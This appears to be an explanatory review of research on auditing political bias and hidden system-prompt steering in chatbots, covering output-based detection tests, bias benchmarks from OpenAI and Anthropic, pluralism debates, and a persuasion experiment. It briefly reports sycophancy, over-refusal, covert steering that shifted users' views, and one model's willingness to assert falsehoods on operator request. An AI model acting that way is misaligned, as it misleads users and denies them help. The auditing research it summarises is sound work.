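Outside auditors can usually see only a product's answers. *Don't Change My View* (September 2025) tests whether they can detect from those answers alone that a provider has changed a system prompt. The auditor asks a few open questions on a topic several times, then does the same later. Software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how similar the average embeddings of the two batches are.

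To test whether a difference could be due to chance, the software pools the old and new answers to each question, shuffles them into two random batches and measures the similarity again, repeating this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce batches at least as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

The researchers tried this with pairs of neutral and biased system prompts, and included some pairs with no change to check for false alarms:

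| Hidden change | Model | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o mini | 95 of 100 |
| Religious outlook | GPT-4o | 95 of 100 |
| Religious outlook | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 of 100 |
| Belief in a political conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 100 of 100 |
| Belief in a political conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 99 of 100 |
| Belief in a political conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 98 of 100 |
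| Conservative Christian outlook added to Grok 4's published prompt | Grok 4 | 50 of 50 |

The conspiracy results are the most impressive, because the prompts told the models not to mention their beliefs and the questions were about politics in general. Grok's perfect score is less informative, because all the tests used the same altered prompt.

The test detects any kind of change. Even correcting a typing error in a system prompt can trigger it, so an auditor still has to examine the answers to find out whether their politics shifted. Repeated use also produces false alarms. With a 5% threshold and independent weekly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, even if the provider changes nothing. A stricter threshold would reduce this chance but would miss some real changes. And if a provider had steered its product since launch, the auditor would have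 no earlier answers to compare.

*Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization* (Helm, Ohata and Priebe, 2026) describes a method that compares an unknown system with systems the auditor already knows to be biased or unbiased, and needs no earlier answers from it. The researchers gave Mistral's mistral-small 100 different system prompts, half of which contained an extra sentence telling the model to prefer natural, time-tested approaches when giving advice. A classifier trained on the answers from 80 of these setups then predicted which of the others contained the sentence.

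The classifier did better than chance and did best with questions that asked for recommendations. Factual questions helped less, as expected for a bias that concerns advice. In a related task, the researchers tried to identify which setups could retrieve a fictional company's restricted documents. Ten questions chosen by their method brought the error close to zero, while about 20 that it rated uninformative left the error above 10%.

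Helm and colleagues also derive a limit on how often an audit will fail because of its questions:

chance of doing no better than guessing ≤ r × ρᵐ + a term that shrinks as the number of known systems grows

Here *m* is the number of questions, *ρ* is the chance that a randomly chosen question reveals nothing about the bias, and *r* is the number of separate ways in which the two groups differ. The estimated value of *r* was 1 in all three practical tasks. If 70% of questions reveal nothing, the chance that ten questions all reveal nothing is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. Adding questions does not shrink the last term, so it cannot make up for having too few known systems.

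The method's main weakness is that it needs known systems. An auditor has to guess which bias to look for and build examples of it that resemble the real product. In the system prompt experiment, every example used the same underlying model, which an auditor of a commercial chatbot may not be able to obtain. The procedure for choosing questions was also only modestly accurate in that experiment, and it did no better than chance with two of the alternative embedding methods.

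Neither method shows whether a shift in answers comes from a system prompt, new weights or stored information about the user. An auditor could narrow this down by asking the API the same questions at the same time, without a system prompt. If the product's answers shift and the API's do not, the system prompt is the likelier cause, provided both run the same model version and the test account has no memory of earlier conversations.

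## How far should a model's answers follow its context?

A voter who asks a chatbot about rent control might want the case for it, the case against it or a fair summary of both. Few people object to a model that can supply all three, but people disagree about what it should do when the user hasn't asked for a particular viewpoint, and about whether someone other than the user may choose one.

### Three kinds of pluralism

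Pluralists start from the fact that reasonable people disagree about values, often in ways that more evidence won't settle. A model with one fixed outlook, however mild, then favours some of its users over others. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three alternatives:

- *Overton pluralism*: the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable.)
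- *Steerable pluralism*: the model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when steered toward it.
- *Distributional pluralism*: the model gives each answer as often as a target population does.

Suppose 90% of a population supports a policy and 10% opposes it. An Overton-pluralistic model explains both positions in every conversation. A distributionally pluralistic model supports the policy in 90% of conversations and opposes it in the rest, so most users see only the majority's argument and a few see only the minority's. That suits a simulated survey but is an odd way to advise individuals. Santurkar and colleagues' alignment scores measure distributional pluralism, so a model that always presented both sides could score badly.

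Each kind of pluralism also requires someone to make a decision. For Overton pluralism, someone must decide which answers count as reasonable. For distributional pluralism, *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks whether the population should be the world's users, a local community, experts or historically marginalised groups. It adds that inequality shapes public opinion, so a model that copies opinion may reproduce existing exclusions while appearing neutral. Steerable pluralism lets users choose a perspective, but a developer must still decide which perspectives to exclude and what to tell users who don't choose one.

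Overton pluralism is also hard to build. Sorensen and colleagues suggest drawing several answers from a model to approximate the range. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, in which one model summarises views generated by other models trained for particular communities. The 2026 work instead uses reinforcement learning to train a single small model to give several perspectives.

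### The same answer, whoever asks

The case for stable answers is strongest when a user has not asked for an answer from a particular outlook. Suppose someone mentions going to church and later asks how immigration affects wages. If a neighbour who asks the same question gets a different answer, both have received a selective account without choosing it or being able to tell that it is selective. They also lose a common set of facts to argue from.

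This is compatible with much of what pluralists want, since a model can give everyone the same answer to a neutral question and still write a partisan speech on request. The two positions conflict over cases in between. A user who writes "I'm a Catholic. How should I think about IVF?" probably wants a Catholic answer but hasn't explicitly asked for one. A model could reduce the conflict by stating which perspective it is answering from.

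A third concern is that whoever writes the system prompt can slant a model's answers without users knowing. A paragraph there can move a model most of the way across a political questionnaire, and an edited prompt apparently changed Grok's answers overnight. This is a concern even if the hidden instructions are mild and the answers are true, because a chatbot's users may assume that everyone gets the same answers, whereas newspaper readers usually know their paper's politics. The more steerable a model is, the easier it is to exploit that assumption.

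Bućan and colleagues want authorised instructions to shift a model's answers predictably, symmetrically and visibly. An auditor can measure predictability and symmetry from the answers, but visibility depends on what the deploying company discloses.

### What a steerability score leaves open

A large shift may mean that a model has *range*, the ability to represent many outlooks well, or that it is sycophantic. A small shift may mean that its answers are consistent or that it avoids the subject. The size of the shift doesn't show which explanation is right. Bućan and colleagues cite earlier research that links large shifts to sycophancy, and suggest that small ones may reflect excessive refusal.

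To tell range from sycophancy, researchers can vary what the user requests separately from what the user reveals:

| | Neutral questions get the same answer whatever the user's politics | Neutral questions get an answer that follows the user's politics |
|---|---|---|
| Model argues either side on request | Range | Range and sycophancy |
| Model does not argue either side on request | Consistency or refusal | Sycophancy without range |

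The most informative prompts would ask for a view the user doesn't hold. If a self-described conservative asks for the best progressive case for rent control, a model that can represent many views should argue it as well as it would for a progressive. A sycophantic model might weaken the case or add objections that the user would like. People who hold the view should judge the result, because a model can shift its answers a long way by repeating slogans that no supporter would recognise.

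When a model's answers hardly change with context, the first step is to count its usable answers. The next is to ask it to describe a view instead of endorsing one, such as how a supporter of rent control would defend it. A consistent model can answer this fully without changing its answer to the original question, while a model that avoids the topic will probably decline again. A poor description would suggest a third explanation, that the model lacks the ability. Bućan and colleagues cite Kabir (2025), who found that refusals often stem from gaps in capability and not from safety rules.

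Bućan and colleagues suggest that hard content filters, which researchers have documented on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, may partly explain why some Chinese models' answers change little with context. Such filters should strongly affect a few topics and not affect the rest, so comparing topics also helps to test this explanation.

### OpenAI's test: does the answer follow the slant?

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with five questions per topic that range from charged liberal through neutral to charged conservative. On immigration, the neutral question is what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative one combines a claim that the country is being invaded with a question about why it doesn't use the military.

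GPT-5 thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a valid reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity score above 0, so a small positive score does not necessarily indicate bias.

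The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted prompts, but moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal prompts had more effect than charged conservative ones. That could reflect a lean in the models, but the published examples are not exact counterparts, so the liberal prompts may be more provocative.

OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses presumably have nothing to do with politics. If one in a thousand were political, almost a tenth of those could be biased without exceeding the estimate.

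### Anthropic's test: do both sides get equal help?

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) appeared a month later, while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing political perspectives, such as asking for a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then grades whether the two responses are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would get a low score if one side received three detailed paragraphs and the other received bullet points.

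| Model | System prompt in the test | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 97% |
| Grok 4 | xAI's published prompt | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude website's prompt | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude website's prompt | 94% |
| GPT-5 | None | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta's published prompt | 66% |

The comparison mixes products that have system prompts with models that have none. Claude's prompt told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 had no prompt, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the scores. But Gemini came first without a prompt, so a model can do well without being told to be even-handed.

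GPT-5, acting as a second grader, agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement among people in a similar exercise. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether such pairs count as even-handed.

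A pair of answers can be even-handed even if neither is balanced, because two equally one-sided essays would pass. Anthropic measures balance within each answer separately. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its responses and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%.

Later Claude models score about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, also reports results from the API without a system prompt. In that setting, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5, and refused 2.1% of the political prompts, down from 5.1%. The improvement in even-handedness came from requests for humorous political stories and for arguments to convince the user. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for the test to show further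 progress.

### Who chooses the yardstick?

A model does well on OpenAI's test if its answer does not follow the slant of the question, but does well on Anthropic's main measure if it follows two opposite requests equally. A model that enthusiastically took each user's side could therefore score highly for even-handedness on Anthropic's measure and badly on OpenAI's test for amplifying the user's views.

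Even "refusal" has no agreed definition. Timoneda counted a reply that described both sides of the abortion debate without endorsing either as a refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic count a reply as a refusal only if it fails to engage, so the same reply might be close to ideal by their standards.

Each company wrote its own definition, trained its models toward similar goals and used its own model as the main grader. Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions, and it accepts that other measures might give quite different results. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) go further by avoiding the term "political bias" because it implies a departure from neutrality, which has no clear definition.

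In their own data, the choice of measure matters a lot. They replayed 1,019 political questions from real ChatGPT conversations through five other models, and three judge models labelled the replies. On the 883 questions for which all three judges gave valid labels, the share of liberal replies exceeded the share of conservative ones by about 7 points for Grok 4.1 Fast and 6 for the original ChatGPT replies. But the judges called 81% of the ChatGPT replies neutral and only 66% of Grok's. Grok took sides more often, but its liberal and conservative replies partly cancelled out in the difference between the two shares.

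Another option is to ask users. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by Andrew Hall and two co-authors in which users overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some popular models. After a small change to the prompt, the answers seemed more neutral and more users trusted them. Users' judgments do not depend on a developer's definition of neutrality, but users may also perceive slant in an accurate answer they dislike.

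### What operators and users may change

Both companies treat political neutrality as a default that others can change. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers can override. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Assume an objective point of view" as a user-level default in the February 2025 version. A user who wants a partisan answer can therefore ask for one.

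OpenAI defends this with a broadly pluralist argument. If it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone.

Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* reports that developers may set content preferences and give the model a specialised role, but may not present it as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. A developer who breaks OpenAI's policies can lose access to the API. These rules directly address the concern about hidden influence, provided that someone detects the breach.

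Anthropic's equivalent document is Claude's constitution, which it also uses in training. Anthropic says the constitution includes the principle of treating political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and the system prompt on the Claude website repeats this instruction. Companies that use Claude through the API don't have to keep this standard and can configure the model to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. The policy bans deceptive political campaigns and fake content meant to influence political debate, but an openly partisan assistant could comply with it.

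Anthropic publishes the constitution partly so that people can tell which of Claude's behaviours it intends, but users cannot learn from it what another company has put in its system prompt. An operator's influence also depends on more than written rules. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to follow system prompts that asked it to assert falsehoods, when it judged them low-harm.

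### Three minutes with a steered model

Hidden steering matters most if it changes what users think. Aldahoul and colleagues tested this by asking 1,523 Americans to support or oppose one policy proposal on each of four topics: gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each topic, they randomly assigned participants either to discuss the proposal with a model for three minutes first or to answer straight away.

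The researchers used models whose survey answers on a topic leaned most clearly liberal or conservative. In the steered conversations, a gentle system prompt told the model to argue the side it already leaned toward. In the unsteered ones, the same models could behave naturally as long as they stayed on topic. Participants saw only a chat box and did not know which version they had.

| Comparison | Shift toward the model's side (percentage points) |
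|---|---|
| Unsteered conversations | −0.2 |
| Steered and unsteered conversations together | +3.5 |
| Steered compared with unsteered | +10.6 |

Explicit steering changed people's stances far more than the models' ordinary answers, which had no detectable effect. Models steered to be conservative roughly doubled the odds of a conservative stance, and models steered to be liberal raised the odds of a liberal stance by about half. Talking to Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it was instructed to present both sides made no detectable difference compared with having no conversation.

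The researchers point out that the 3.5-point average exceeds the 0.7 to 2.3 points by which campaign advertisements moved vote choice in earlier studies. The average combines a large effect in some conversations with almost none in others, so it depends on the proportion of conversations that were steered. Policy opinions may also be easier to move than votes.

The unsteered result rules out effects as large as the smallest one the researchers had decided in advance to treat as meaningful, but it doesn't rule out smaller ones. If odds convert to percentage points at the same rate as in the other results, the upper end of its confidence interval is a shift of roughly 1.4 percentage points, which is as large as some of the advertising effects.

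The unsteered models also may not have expressed their lean at all. The researchers chose them for their answers to forced-choice survey questions, but models often reply neutrally in ordinary conversation. The result is good evidence that a lean in survey answers need not influence users, but weaker evidence that users would resist a lean once a model expressed it.

Participants who knew more about language models or followed more news were not detectably harder to persuade, but participants changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. The researchers had not predicted this difference and want to see it replicated.

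Participants reported all of these stances immediately after one short conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues expect the effect of a single chat to fade, as the effects of advertisements usually do, though repeated use of the same assistant could renew it. They also suspect that users are less guarded when they don't know that a model is arguing a side. An experiment could test this by telling half the participants about the system prompt and measuring whether that reduces the model's influence.
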